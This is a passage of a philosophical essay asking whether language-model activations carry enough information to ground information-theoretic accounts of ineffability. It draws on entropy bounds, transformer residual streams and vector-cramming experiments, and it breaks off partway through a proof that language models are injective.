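# Are Language Model Activations Rich Enough for Information-Based Accounts of Ineffability?

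## From wide activations to indescribable states: the argument and its terms

Something is ineffable if it is hard or impossible to put into words. Philosophers of mind use the term mostly for experience. A person who tastes coffee can say a good deal about the taste, but whatever they say seems to fall short of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counted this apparent shortfall among his reasons for thinking that consciousness, as people usually conceive it, is an illusion. Others have concluded from the same shortfall that experience contains something non-physical.

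Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, propose that an experience is rich because the underlying state contains a lot of information, and ineffable because most of that information is lost on the way to speech. For example, someone who reports having seen a fat cat leaves out the cat's colour, its pose and the room around it. A message of *n* characters from a 256-character alphabet takes at most 8*n* bits to write down, while the activity of up to about 100 billion neurons determines the state of the brain. This explanation doesn't require anything non-physical.

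Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to be a clear case of the same mismatch. They represent each piece of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers but produce only one word or piece of a word at a time. Whether this means they have states they cannot describe depends on how much information the lists hold, which their length alone does not determine.

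### From text to vectors and back

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, stay the same after training. Running text through the network produces intermediate numbers, called the model's "state", which differ from one text to the next. Most current language models use a design called the transformer.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. "The sky is" would probably become three tokens. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, which also has to encode the token's position in the text. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running record the model keeps at each token position. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework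 for Transformer Circuits*, the vector may have hundreds of coordinates in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components. An attention component brings in information from other positions. A feed-forward network (also known as an MLP) then does further computation on one position at a time. As the background notes to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explain, attention can draw on the current position and all earlier ones, but never on later ones. Both components add their results to the vector already in place. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

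$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers write to it and later layers read from it. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it.

In "The sky is", the vector at the position of "is" encodes little more than the token itself at the bottom of the layer stack. Attention can then add information about "sky". By the top of the stack, the vector has become a basis for predicting the next token. The vector at one position can therefore hold a good deal about words at other positions, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues prefer the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding".

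To produce output, the model normalises the final vector $h_L$ and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)),$$

where LN is the normalisation. The last step, in the account of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), is to sample one token from these probabilities. The program appends that token ("blue", say) to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

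### Three things "the state" can mean

Anthropic researchers, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper of July 2026, display their readings of a model as a table with a cell for every combination of position and layer. The same picture helps to pin down what "the model's state" refers to. Let token positions run from left to right and layers from bottom to top, with one residual-stream vector in each cell. Three different objects then go by the name of state:

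- **One activation** is the vector in a single cell: one position, one layer.
- **One layer at all positions** is a full row of the table. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) uses "residual stream" in this broader sense, for the list of vectors that all the tokens have at a given layer.
- **All layers at all positions** is the whole table, every vector that the model computed while processing the text.

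In a hypothetical model of ordinary size, with 4,096 coordinates and fifty layers, processing a text of a thousand tokens, one activation has 4,096 numbers, one layer at all positions has about 4.1 million, and the whole table has about 205 million. A claim that "the state" is too big to describe could therefore be true of the whole table but false of a single cell. Here, "activation" on its own always means a single cell of the table.

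Similarly, we can describe a brain's activity by its pattern at an instant or by its trajectory over a second or so. Ji and colleagues treat experience as depending on the trajectory.

The table also shows that the output is narrow for the person reading it, who has only the words. While the model computes its tenth output token, attention can still draw on the vectors at all the earlier positions, so the model's later computation has access to far more than the words produced so far.

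### Bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose, in an example adapted from Ji and colleagues, that a lamp shows one of eight equally likely colours. Asking whether the colour is among the first four leaves four possibilities, and two more questions of the same kind narrow these to two and then to one. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^3 = 8$ colours, so the lamp's colour carries 3 bits.

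Entropy generalises this to choices that are not equally likely. If $X$ is the colour and $p(x)$ the probability of each colour, then

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

which is the average number of bits it takes to specify the colour. A lamp that always shows red has an entropy of zero, since nobody learns anything by looking at it. A lamp that is red half the time, and otherwise shows one of the other seven colours at random, comes to about 2.4 bits.

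Suppose that an observer of the first lamp reports only whether its colour is warm or cool, and that four of the possible colours are warm and four are cool. The report supplies 1 bit and leaves 2 unspecified. On an information-based account, those 2 missing bits are the ineffability of the colour relative to that report.

Entropy depends on how many alternatives there are and how likely each one is, not on how much space it takes to record them. Computers commonly store a colour as three 8-bit numbers, for red, green and blue. A log of the lamp in that format uses 24 bits per entry, but each entry carries 3 bits of information, because only eight of the roughly 16.8 million possible entries ever occur. Each entry would still carry 3 bits if the colour were stored as a vector of 4,096 coordinates.

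A model's output can also be measured in bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. The essay *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes this figure from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* and compares it with the residual stream, which has thousands of numbers, each about 16 bits in a format that models often use. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for designs that would feed the vectors themselves back into the model, so that its chain of reasoning need not pass through words.) After "The sky is", a few continuations take most of the probability, so the next token carries much less than 16.6 bits. Some of the information it does carry comes from random sampling and can't be used to infer anything about the model's state.

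*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* divides the information loss into two steps: the model compresses the residual stream into a distribution over tokens, then loses more by sampling a single token. The first step may lose less than this suggests, at least for the final vector. The distribution has one probability for each token in the vocabulary, and there are more tokens than the vector has coordinates. With enough precision, and if the unembedding matrix keeps different vectors distinct, somebody who saw all the probabilities could recover the normalised final vector. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the unembedding is concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, so much of the vector might affect the probabilities only faintly. Sampling loses much more, because it replaces the whole distribution with one token, which is all that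 an ordinary reader sees.

### The argument

Ji and colleagues wrote about brains, and transformers come up only in passing in their conclusion. Carried over to language models, their reasoning becomes an argument with three premises and two inferences:

1. The internal state of a language model is high-dimensional.
2. A high-dimensional state holds a large amount of information.
3. The model's output is narrow.
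4. So any report the model gives of its state leaves out most of the information in that state.
5. So the model has states it cannot describe.

Premise 1 is true by construction if "high-dimensional" only means having many coordinates. This is so for a single activation, and the whole table has even more coordinates.

Premise 3 is true of a single token, but a report can run to many tokens. Ji and colleagues make the same point about people: a picture worth a thousand words is not thereby ineffable, because one can say a thousand words. A report of a hundred tokens can carry at most about 1,660 bits, and this limit grows in proportion to the report's length. A paragraph might in principle convey everything in an activation if it held 1,500 bits, but not if it held 50,000.

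Step 4 follows by subtraction. A report cannot supply more information about a state than the report contains, so any information in the state beyond that amount is lost. Loss is inevitable only when the state holds much more information than the report. Without premise 2, information could still be lost, as when the observer of the lamp lost 2 of 3 bits by choosing a vague word, but the loss would not be inevitable.

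The remaining premise, premise 2, infers the amount of information from the number of coordinates. The inference is invalid, as the lamp in 4,096 coordinates shows, but the premise could still be true of actual language models, and there is a decent reason to expect that it is. Elhage and colleagues argue that the components of a transformer must share limited space in the residual stream. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so halfway up a fifty-layer model the stream carries the output of a hundred times as many neurons as it has coordinates. The same researchers also saw hints that some components mainly delete what earlier layers wrote, which would make sense if space were scarce. A crowded stream probably carries a lot of information, but it may not, because a thousand components that all write consequences of the same few facts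 add little. Premise 2 and steps 4 and 5, which depend on it, therefore need to be tested against measurements.

Step 5 also has a gap, because leaving something out of a report is different from being unable to report it. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, people who glimpsed a grid of letters could name the letters in whichever row the experimenter then asked for, but could not report the whole grid before it faded from memory. A language model might similarly be able to answer any particular question about its state but unable to give all the answers in one paragraph. Or there might be parts of its state that it could not put into words in response to any question. The phrase "states it cannot describe" covers both possibilities, and showing that the report contains fewer bits than the state does not distinguish them.

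The five steps also don't establish whether a language model has experiences. Ji and colleagues take for granted that people have conscious states and ask why those states resist description, though they allow that their model may not settle every question about how consciousness relates to the physical world. For a language model, we can't start from that assumption. The same loss of information occurs in any system that maps a large state onto a short message. A phone that labels a twelve-megapixel photograph "beach" discards nearly everything in the file, and nobody takes this as evidence that the phone has experiences. The Anthropic researchers, who study which internal representations a model can put into words, likewise take no position on how that ability relates to subjective experience.

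## What "rich" means in accounts of ineffability

Whether a high-dimensional state holds much information depends on how the amount of information is defined. Ji and colleagues define it and trace where information is lost between the senses and speech.

### Richness and ineffability in bits

On their account, the richness of a state is its entropy, $H(X)$, where $X$ stands for a type of state, such as the experience of seeing some face or other. Ineffability is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows the output $Y$:

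$$H(X|Y) = H(X) - I(X;Y).$$

Here $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that $Y$ gives about $X$. For the warm-or-cool report on the eight-colour lamp, the ineffability $H(X|Y)$ is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Ineffability therefore comes in degrees, and effability is its negative. If the observer says "the lamp is on" whatever the colour, the report gives no information about the colour, and $H(X|Y)$ equals $H(X)$. So richness is the special case of ineffability where the report never varies.

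Entropy is a property of a whole distribution of states. To measure a single state, Ji and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity. Their second definition of richness is $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints $x$ and stops. Their second definition of ineffability is $K(x|y)$, the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$ as input.

The two measures can disagree. The lamp that always shows red has an entropy of zero, but a program that prints this red as three 8-bit numbers needs up to 24 bits, plus some overhead, because nothing about the lamp's habits comes with it for free. In general, the average complexity exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution itself, give or take a constant $c$:

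$$0 \le \mathbb{E}[K(x)] - H(X) \le K(p) + c.$$

Ji and colleagues give two reasons for using Kolmogorov complexity. First, the probability distribution that entropy requires may be unavailable. Calculating the entropy of a book, for example, would require the probability of every possible book. Second, entropy ignores content. Suppose that whenever Alice thinks and talks about tennis, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven. The conditional entropy of Alice's thought given Bob's is low because their thoughts are reliably paired, even though Bob has understood nothing. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity is high because Beethoven is a poor starting point for reconstructing tennis. Ji and colleagues recommend Kolmogorov complexity for communication between people, and regard entropy as equivalent in practice when the distribution is known. Entropy over a chosen body of text is the more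 natural measure for a language model, because a researcher can run as many texts as they like and record the resulting activations.

### From input to report

Ji and colleagues model a single person as a chain of variables:

$$D \to V \to X \to A \to M, \qquad S = f(X).$$

$D$ is the input from outside. $V$ is the state of many subprocesses, such as those in sensory areas. $X$ is the trajectory of working memory, the sequence of activity patterns in the small store that holds whatever the person is attending to. $A$ is the attractor in which the trajectory ends, and $M$ is the verbal message. The conscious experience $S$ is a fixed but unspecified function of the trajectory, so it might reflect the whole trajectory or only its end point.

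An attractor is a pattern of activity that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of whichever dip it starts in. The set of starting points that lead to one attractor is its basin. Basins don't overlap, so they divide a continuous space of states into discrete regions that we can label with words. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment by Sussillo and Barak in which an artificial network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each. After training, the network had eight attractors, one for each combination of signs.

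The attractor matters for reports because, according to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious by entering a limited store that processes across the brain can read. A pattern needs to last perhaps 100 milliseconds before other processes can use it. Ji and colleagues infer that speech receives $A$ but never $X$.

The loss from trajectory to attractor follows from writing the joint entropy of the two in two ways:

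$$H(X,A) = H(X) + H(A|X) = H(A) + H(X|A).$$

The trajectory determines the attractor, so $H(A|X) = 0$. Several trajectories end in the same attractor, so $H(X|A) > 0$. Together, these imply $H(A) < H(X)$. The same reasoning gives $H(S) \le H(X)$, so the experience can't be richer than the underlying trajectory.

Other steps in the chain may involve noise, and a noisy step can produce an output with more entropy than its input. A speaker who picks among synonyms by tossing a coin adds a bit to the message, but the extra bit concerns only the coin. What a later step can never do is add information about an earlier one. Statisticians call this the data processing inequality. Since $M$ depends on the experience only by way of the attractor, $I(S;M) \le I(S;A)$, and subtracting each side from $H(S)$ gives

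$$H(S|M) \ge H(S|A).$$

So the experience is at least as ineffable relative to the words as it is relative to the attractor. The trajectory's entropy also can't exceed the total entropy of the subprocess states plus that of any noise. In a system without noise, all of that entropy comes from the inputs.

These results establish the direction of the loss but not how much information is lost. In the three-channel network, the attractor carries at most 3 bits, and a message such as "+1, −1, +1" conveys all of them. Ji and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that people's words leave out part of the attractor. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how much information the attractor holds.

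### A count of neurons is not an entropy

Ji and colleagues judge the size of the loss by comparing $8n$ bits of text with about 100 billion neurons. They similarly expect a large loss one step earlier, from trajectory to attractor, because trajectories specify the activity of billions of neurons, whereas working memory seems to hold only a handful of items.

To show that some loss is inevitable, one needs an upper bound on the information in the message, which $8n$ provides, and a lower bound on the entropy of the state. The number of neurons gives only an upper bound on that entropy. If each neuron is either firing or silent, 100 billion of them can carry at most 100 billion bits, and they reach that limit only if each fires half the time and independently of the others. If each fires 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 8 billion bits. If they all fire in unison, the whole brain carries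 at most 1 bit, however many neurons it has.

Brains are nowhere near the last case, but attractors do introduce some correlation. Ji and colleagues point out that attractors concentrate activity in a small part of the space of possible states, and that a system which reaches its attractors faster and stays there longer has less rich states. Two brains with the same number of neurons could therefore differ greatly in richness. They also cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, in which each local population of neurons had one to three modes of response and switched abruptly between them. A classifier that received only the mode of each population identified the sound correctly 86.2% of the time, against 87.3% for one that received the full activity. A choice among three modes carries at most about 1.6 bits, however many neurons take part. The discarded activity may have carried information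 about something other than the sound, but the example shows that the number of units can far exceed the entropy that matters for a given task.

The measured richness of a continuous state also depends on how finely it is recorded. A firing rate varies continuously, so recording it twice as finely doubles the number of possible values and adds at most one bit per neuron. Repeating this makes the state look as rich as one likes. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that states are in a computer's floating-point format, and they acknowledge that this rounding itself loses information. The format fixes the number of possible values, but it doesn't determine which differences between them matter. The system could never report a difference too small to affect any later process.

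### What a state has to be like

Ji and colleagues do not draw up a list of requirements, but their account implies four for a system whose states are ineffable because they are rich:

1. The states that the system actually enters have high entropy, well above what a report can carry. The number of states that its parts could form in principle is only a ceiling on this.
2. The entropy is high at a stated resolution, and differences at that resolution affect later processing.
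3. Reports draw on the state, either directly or through something computed from it.
4. The system has some signal that information was lost.

The third requirement excludes many states, such as those of a person's liver cells. These states are highly specific and almost none of that information reaches speech, but nobody regards their liver as ineffable in the relevant sense. The figure of 100 billion neurons is also too broad, since it includes neurons that only help to regulate breathing or balance. Ji and colleagues distinguish between direct access, where a variable is itself the input to a process, and informational access, where the input only shares information with the variable. Speech has direct access to the attractor and informational access to the trajectory.

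Information can be lost without the fourth requirement, but the requirement is needed to explain why people say they can't put all of their experience into words. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attractor might include an estimate of the size of its own basin, which measures how many different trajectories lead to it. A person in Sperling's experiment could then report four letters from one row and correctly add that there had been more. This is a hypothesis about brains, and they offer no direct evidence for it. But without something of this kind, a system could lose nearly all the information in its states and have no grounds for calling them ineffable.

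### Is high entropy enough?

Ji and colleagues identify the richness of experience with $H(S)$, and the entropy of neural activity sets only an upper bound on it. Much neuroscience assumes that the two are more closely linked. The entropic brain hypothesis holds that richer experiences go with more entropic brain activity, which fits the progression from anaesthesia through ordinary waking to the vivid experiences that LSD or psilocybin produces.

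Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026), in *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*, argue that the link does not hold for minimal phenomenal experiences, in which people are awake but report little or no content. Several studies have found high diversity in the brain signals of meditators in deep absorption, and there are tentative signs of the same under the drug 5-MeO-DMT. So brain entropy seems to be high both when experience has a great deal of content and when it has almost none.

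Their proposal is that richness follows the complexity of the brain's model of the world. They measure this by how far a person's beliefs after the evidence, $Q$, have moved from their beliefs before it, $P$:

$$D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P] = \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose an observer expects all eight colours of the lamp equally, then looks and becomes certain that it is red. The observer's beliefs have moved by 3 bits and now have an entropy of 0 bits. If fog hides the lamp and the observer still considers all eight colours equally likely, the beliefs have moved by 0 bits and their entropy is 3 bits, the highest possible. On this hypothesis, sensory signals in psychedelic states keep changing loosely held beliefs by a large amount, so entropy and complexity (how far beliefs move) are both high. In deep absorption, the brain gives those signals little weight, so beliefs stay spread out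 but barely move.

Mago and colleagues illustrate the difference with cream mixing into coffee. Entropy rises throughout, but the cup is hardest to describe halfway through, when there are swirls. Once the cream is fully mixed in, "brown all over" is enough. But if the description must give the position of every particle, the fully mixed cup is the hardest to describe. Which stage is hardest to describe therefore depends on how detailed the description must be, as in the second of the four requirements above.

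The hypothesis is mostly conceptual so far, and the usual measures of signal diversity aren't good measures of the complexity it refers to. The hypothesis is consistent with Ji and colleagues' inequality, since $H(S)$ may be far below $H(X)$, but it undermines the inference that a state is rich because its activity is unpredictable. Entropy that is noise, or that later processing treats as noise, shouldn't count towards the first requirement.

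Some theorists use "information" in a sense that entropy doesn't measure. In integrated information theory, the relevant information is the difference a system makes to its own states, and every experience is fully specific. Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, object that this makes it hard to explain why seeing a tiger is more informative than dreaming of one. An estimate of $H(X)$ would not show how rich an experience is in integrated information theory's sense.

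### Ineffability without richness

An older explanation attributes ineffability to simplicity rather than richness. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, describes a tradition that holds that qualia, the ways things look, taste or sound to a person, are ineffable at least partly because they are simple. On this view, someone describing a taste to a person who has never had it has "nothing to get hold of", since the taste has no parts.

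Zoltan Jakab has developed a version of this idea in terms of mental representation, which Metzinger and Walde describe and criticise in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*. Jakab calls an experience ineffable if no description of it, however well understood, can give that experience to someone who has never had it. For a description to work, the experience must have parts that the person can notice and could also experience separately, and the listener must already know those parts and have names for them. "Imagine a blue triangle" works for a listener who knows blue and triangles. Orange has parts on this view, red and yellow. A unique hue, such as a red with no tinge of yellow or blue, has none and can only be described as unmixed. Jakab ties the limits of what people can express to the limits of the information that the state represents. A unique hue is ineffable because it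 represents so little, which is nearly the reverse of Ji and colleagues' explanation.

The first of Metzinger and Walde's three objections is a regress. If red had parts, either those parts would be simple, and so ineffable, or they would have further parts, and the description would never end. Metzinger and Walde conclude that a lack of structure can't be the reason for ineffability. I don't think this works against Jakab, because at every stage what can't be described is whatever has no parts, as he would predict.

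The second objection is empirical. When a uniform colour fills a person's whole visual field, it typically fades within three to six minutes. In an experiment from the 1950s, 80% of reports after three minutes described a field with no colour, and in another, five of sixteen observers stopped having any visual experience. So no colour can be experienced on its own, and by Jakab's criterion even orange lacks parts. This is a problem for his distinction between red and orange, although it would mean that his explanation covers more colours than he intended.

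Their third objection concerns shades that people can't recognise on a later occasion, and it introduces another explanation of ineffability, that experience is too fine-grained for memory. Metzinger and Walde report the philosopher Diana Raffman's observation that people can tell two very similar shades apart side by side, such as turquoise34 and turquoise35, but can't say which one they are seeing when it appears alone after a short break. The exceptions are pure red, yellow, green and blue. Jakab concludes that inner states which a person's mind can't handle differently don't indicate different things to that person. Metzinger and Walde find this too strong, since people can distinguish the two turquoises by attention when both are in view. They hold that people can pick out thousands of shades by attention, but can reliably recognise only those four fully specific ones in thought. They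 conclude that people can't even think about the rest, let alone name them. Roden, in *Nature's Dark Domain*, takes such shades to be a part of experience that people can't reach by reflecting on it.

Alternatively, the same finding could mean that people who see one surface by itself have only a few dozen different colour responses, and that the finer distinctions arise when two surfaces are side by side. In that case, no finer detail would be lost in memory.

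### Seeing a shade of red

Suppose someone looks at a paint chip and says "It's red". The chip's shade is red25, Abath's label in *Nonconceptual Content and Recognitional Capacities* for a shade that only a concept narrower than "red" could specify. Suppose also that the person can distinguish 4,096 equally likely shades and would call 128 of them red.

On the Shannon version of Ji and colleagues' account, the shade carries 12 bits, and the word "red" leaves 128 possibilities open, so 7 bits are lost. A speaker with a longer colour vocabulary could avoid this loss by supplying the 7 bits in a few more words. Ji and colleagues would reply that the experience of red contains far more than a position in colour space, since people also find red warm and aggressive and have many other associations with it. The shade is therefore rich only if the state contains all of this at once. No one has counted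 the bits, and a defender of Jakab could say that the associations are separate experiences that happen to accompany a simple one.

The harder case is a listener who has been blind from birth. Here Ji and colleagues use the Kolmogorov version. Let $p$ describe how the speaker's brain behaves and $\tilde p$ how the listener's does. The average ineffability of the experience $s$, given the message $m$ and the listener's brain, then satisfies

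$$\mathbb{E}[K(s|m,\tilde p)] \le H(S|m) + K(p|\tilde p) + c.$$

The term $K(p|\tilde p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the speaker's brain given the listener's. They apply this to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Knowing how brains respond to red doesn't give her a brain that responds that way, so $K(p|\tilde p)$ can still be large. This is a sensible diagnosis, but a large $K(p|\tilde p)$ only raises the upper bound on ineffability, so the inequality doesn't prove that red is highly ineffable to her. The diagnosis also explains the most famous case of ineffability mainly by the difference between two brains, rather than by the size of the speaker's state.

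Taken literally, the Complex Brain Hypothesis implies that the richness of seeing red25 depends on what the viewer expected. Someone who has just seen a hundred identical chips changes their beliefs very little on seeing the next one, so their experience should be less rich than that of someone who opens a box and finds the chip inside. That may be right about the whole episode, but it doesn't explain why the shade itself should be hard to describe.

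Dennett would deny that any further quality of redness remains once we have listed everything the person can do with the shade, including the comparisons and associations they can make. In one of his thought experiments, someone wakes to find that grass looks red. A surgeon may have altered the early visual pathway or only the links to memories of how grass used to look, and the person could not tell which from their experience. Dennett accepts that experiences have properties, and he proposes replacements for the traditional notion of qualia at the end of the essay. So he can agree that a report of red25 leaves out information but deny that the missing information is a quale.

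According to Jakab, red25 may be partly describable, for instance if it is slightly bluish. But its redness cannot be described, however long the speaker's report is, and a listener can grasp it only by seeing something red.

On Raffman's account, the speaker could have lost the 7 bits before choosing any words. A catalogue number would convey them easily, but the speaker can't tell which number applies without a chart to hold against the chip. The speaker's state then holds 12 bits, less than the 16.6 that a single token can carry, and the speaker still can't say which shade it was. Similarly, if measurements showed that a language model's activations hold few bits, a report could in principle include everything in them, but the model might still lack words for what they represent.

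## How much a residual stream could hold, and how much its input supplies

An activation can't hold more bits than its format allows, or more information than the text that produced it contains. For prompts of ordinary length, the text is by far the tighter limit.

### The capacity of one vector

An activation with 4,096 coordinates, each stored as a 16-bit number, has a nominal capacity of 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most about 17 bits, and 65,536 bits would be enough to list about 3,860 arbitrary tokens.

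Nominal capacity counts every bit pattern as a separate state. This overestimates usable capacity, because a common 16-bit format uses eight bits for the exponent and can represent magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but activations use only a small part of that range. Neighbouring values in this format also differ by less than 1%. If the model's output depended on such small differences, ordinary rounding errors would change it.

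Information theory has a formula for how much gets through when disturbances blur a signal. Suppose that the useful part of each coordinate varies with average power $S$ (its mean squared size) and that random disturbances of average power $N$ affect every coordinate independently. The most that $d$ coordinates can then carry reliably is

$$C = \frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right).$$

A reader can tell apart roughly $\sqrt{1+S/N}$ levels in each coordinate. If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, that makes two levels, or one bit per coordinate, so 4,096 coordinates carry 4,096 bits, a sixteenth of the nominal capacity. Carrying the full 16 bits per coordinate would require a signal about four billion times as strong as the noise.

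The ratio of 3 is only an illustration. A network that runs without randomness has no literal noise, so $N$ has to stand for whatever disturbs the state, such as rounding and leftover contributions from unrelated components. Real disturbances also don't affect all coordinates equally. Even so, the formula is better than the nominal figure at reflecting the requirement that differences between states must affect later processing.

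### Packing a passage into one vector

Another way to test capacity is to store as much text as possible in a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of a language model and placed one extra vector in front of a passage, where a token's vector would normally go. This vector is therefore the starting value of the residual stream at its position. They began with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, until the model predicted each token of the passage from the vector and the tokens before it. Every passage needed its own vector, and the longest passages took 10 to 20 minutes each.

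A length counted as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. On extracts from books, Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, succeeded at 1,568 tokens and failed at 2,048, the next length tested.

The model can guess part of any passage without help, so the number of tokens overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured cross-entropy, which adds up $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The fall in cross-entropy when the model receives the vector is the information gain:

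$$C_H = H_{\text{model}} - H_{\text{model + vector}}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain averaged 4,866 bits on books and 4,769 on fan fiction published after the model's release. On random words it was 4,541 bits, although only 792 tokens fitted. The limit therefore depended on how unpredictable the passage was to the model rather than on its length. Each model had a threshold in bits. Passages below it were reproduced in full, and passages above it had their cross-entropy reduced by a roughly constant amount.

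The 4,866 bits are about 7% of the nominal capacity, or 1.2 bits per coordinate, which is what the noise formula gives for a signal-to-noise ratio of just over 4. The 1,568 tokens would take up less space as ordinary characters than the vector does. Width alone doesn't determine the result, since five models with 2,048 coordinates each gained between 713 and 2,120 bits, with the newer models at the high end.

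Predicting each token from a correct beginning is easier than writing the passage unaided, where one early mistake can throw off everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced only about 40% of the 1,568 tokens when it had to continue from its own output. They then lengthened the passage one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each step. On average 1,438 tokens fitted, with a gain of 4,391 bits, so the estimate holds up under a stricter test. When they restricted the search for each passage to 256 dimensions, the average rose to 1,697 tokens. Restricting the search can't increase how much a vector can hold, so the search method must have been part of what limited the earlier result, and the true capacity is probably higher.

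### Why the packed vector is unusual

None of this shows how much a model stores in an activation during ordinary processing. The optimiser loaded more than 4,000 bits at a position where Llama-3.1-8B normally starts with one of the 128,256 vectors in its embedding table, which carries at most 17 bits. Activations in later layers can carry more, because attention adds information from earlier tokens. But the optimiser could choose any 4,096 numbers, whereas these activations are limited to what one pass through fixed weights produces.

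Networks that have to produce such vectors in a single pass do much worse. According to Kuratov and colleagues, learned encoders rarely achieve lossless compression beyond about ten tokens per vector. *CoRoVA* (2025), which presents a code-completion system, reports that a small network trained to output packed vectors directly could only memorise a small set of them. It also reports that the same text could correspond to vectors that lie far apart, and that a slight change to a packed vector often made the model write a completely different text. Some of the capacity that optimisation reaches is therefore too fragile to count by the standard of the noise formula.

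Packed vectors also interfere with the model's other work. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions with a packed version of the text placed before the original. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would score 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Blocking attention to the packed vector in the first few layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the passage. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting a text without giving it the content in a form it can use for anything else.

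The experiments show that a transformer can read thousands of bits out of one vector, so a single activation could be rich, but they don't show whether activations usually are.

### What the input supplies

Let $D$ be the text that a model has processed so far and $X$ its activations. The weights are fixed and no step inside the network is random, so the text determines the activations and $H(X|D) = 0$. As with a trajectory and its attractor, the joint entropy of the two is then just that of the text, so $H(D) = H(X) + H(D|X)$, and therefore

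$$H(X) \le H(D).$$

This is the input bound. It holds whether $X$ is one activation, one layer at all positions or the whole table, however much the layers repeat one another. In the hypothetical fifty-layer model, a thousand tokens produce about 205 million numbers, which take up 3.3 billion bits of storage, but together they hold no more Shannon information than the tokens do.

Ji and colleagues place a looser bound on working memory, because their noise term includes traces of the brain's own history as well as random neural activity. A person can therefore be in a different state each time they enter the same dark, silent room, whereas a language model has the same activations every time it receives the same text, apart from small rounding differences on parallel hardware.

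The input $D$ includes the model's own earlier output, because each token the model samples becomes part of the text it reads. Random sampling therefore adds entropy through the text. Entropy depends on how much the text varies, so a developer's standing instructions may run to thousands of tokens and supply no bits if they are identical in every conversation.

To calculate the bound, we need to estimate the information in a token. Dividing the 4,391 bits that Tarasov and colleagues measured by 1,438 tokens gives about 3 bits per token for books, using Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. Cross-entropy under any model is on average at least as large as the true entropy, so a better predictor would give a lower figure. Other kinds of text, such as a list of random words, can contain much more information per token.

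At an assumed 3 bits per token, a 50-token prompt supplies 150 bits and a 1,000-token prompt supplies 3,000, or 0.2% and 4.6% of the nominal capacity of a single activation. The input is the tighter limit until about 21,800 tokens, when it supplies as many bits as the vector can nominally hold. Current models accept inputs that long, so for very long documents the width of the vector becomes the tighter limit.

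For short prompts, the premise that a high-dimensional state holds a large amount of information fails, at least on the Shannon measure. At the same 3 bits per token, a 100-token report in ordinary prose carries 300 bits, twice what a 50-token prompt supplies. The simplest report that leaves nothing out is a verbatim copy of the prompt, since anyone with the copy and the weights can run the model and recompute every activation exactly. Copying the prompt is hardly what people mean by describing a state, but the missing information $H(X|M)$ is zero. With 1,000 tokens of input, a 100-token report might have to leave out most of the information, while a report as long as the input would not.

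### Different prompts, different activations

An activation could carry much less information than the input bound allows if the network discarded some of it. Several transformer operations look as if they should do this, such as normalisation, which maps many vectors to the same one. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard conditions, different prompts lead to different activations at the last position. The map from prompts to these activations is therefore injective, or one-to-one.

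The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any two different prompts, and treat the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough that this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
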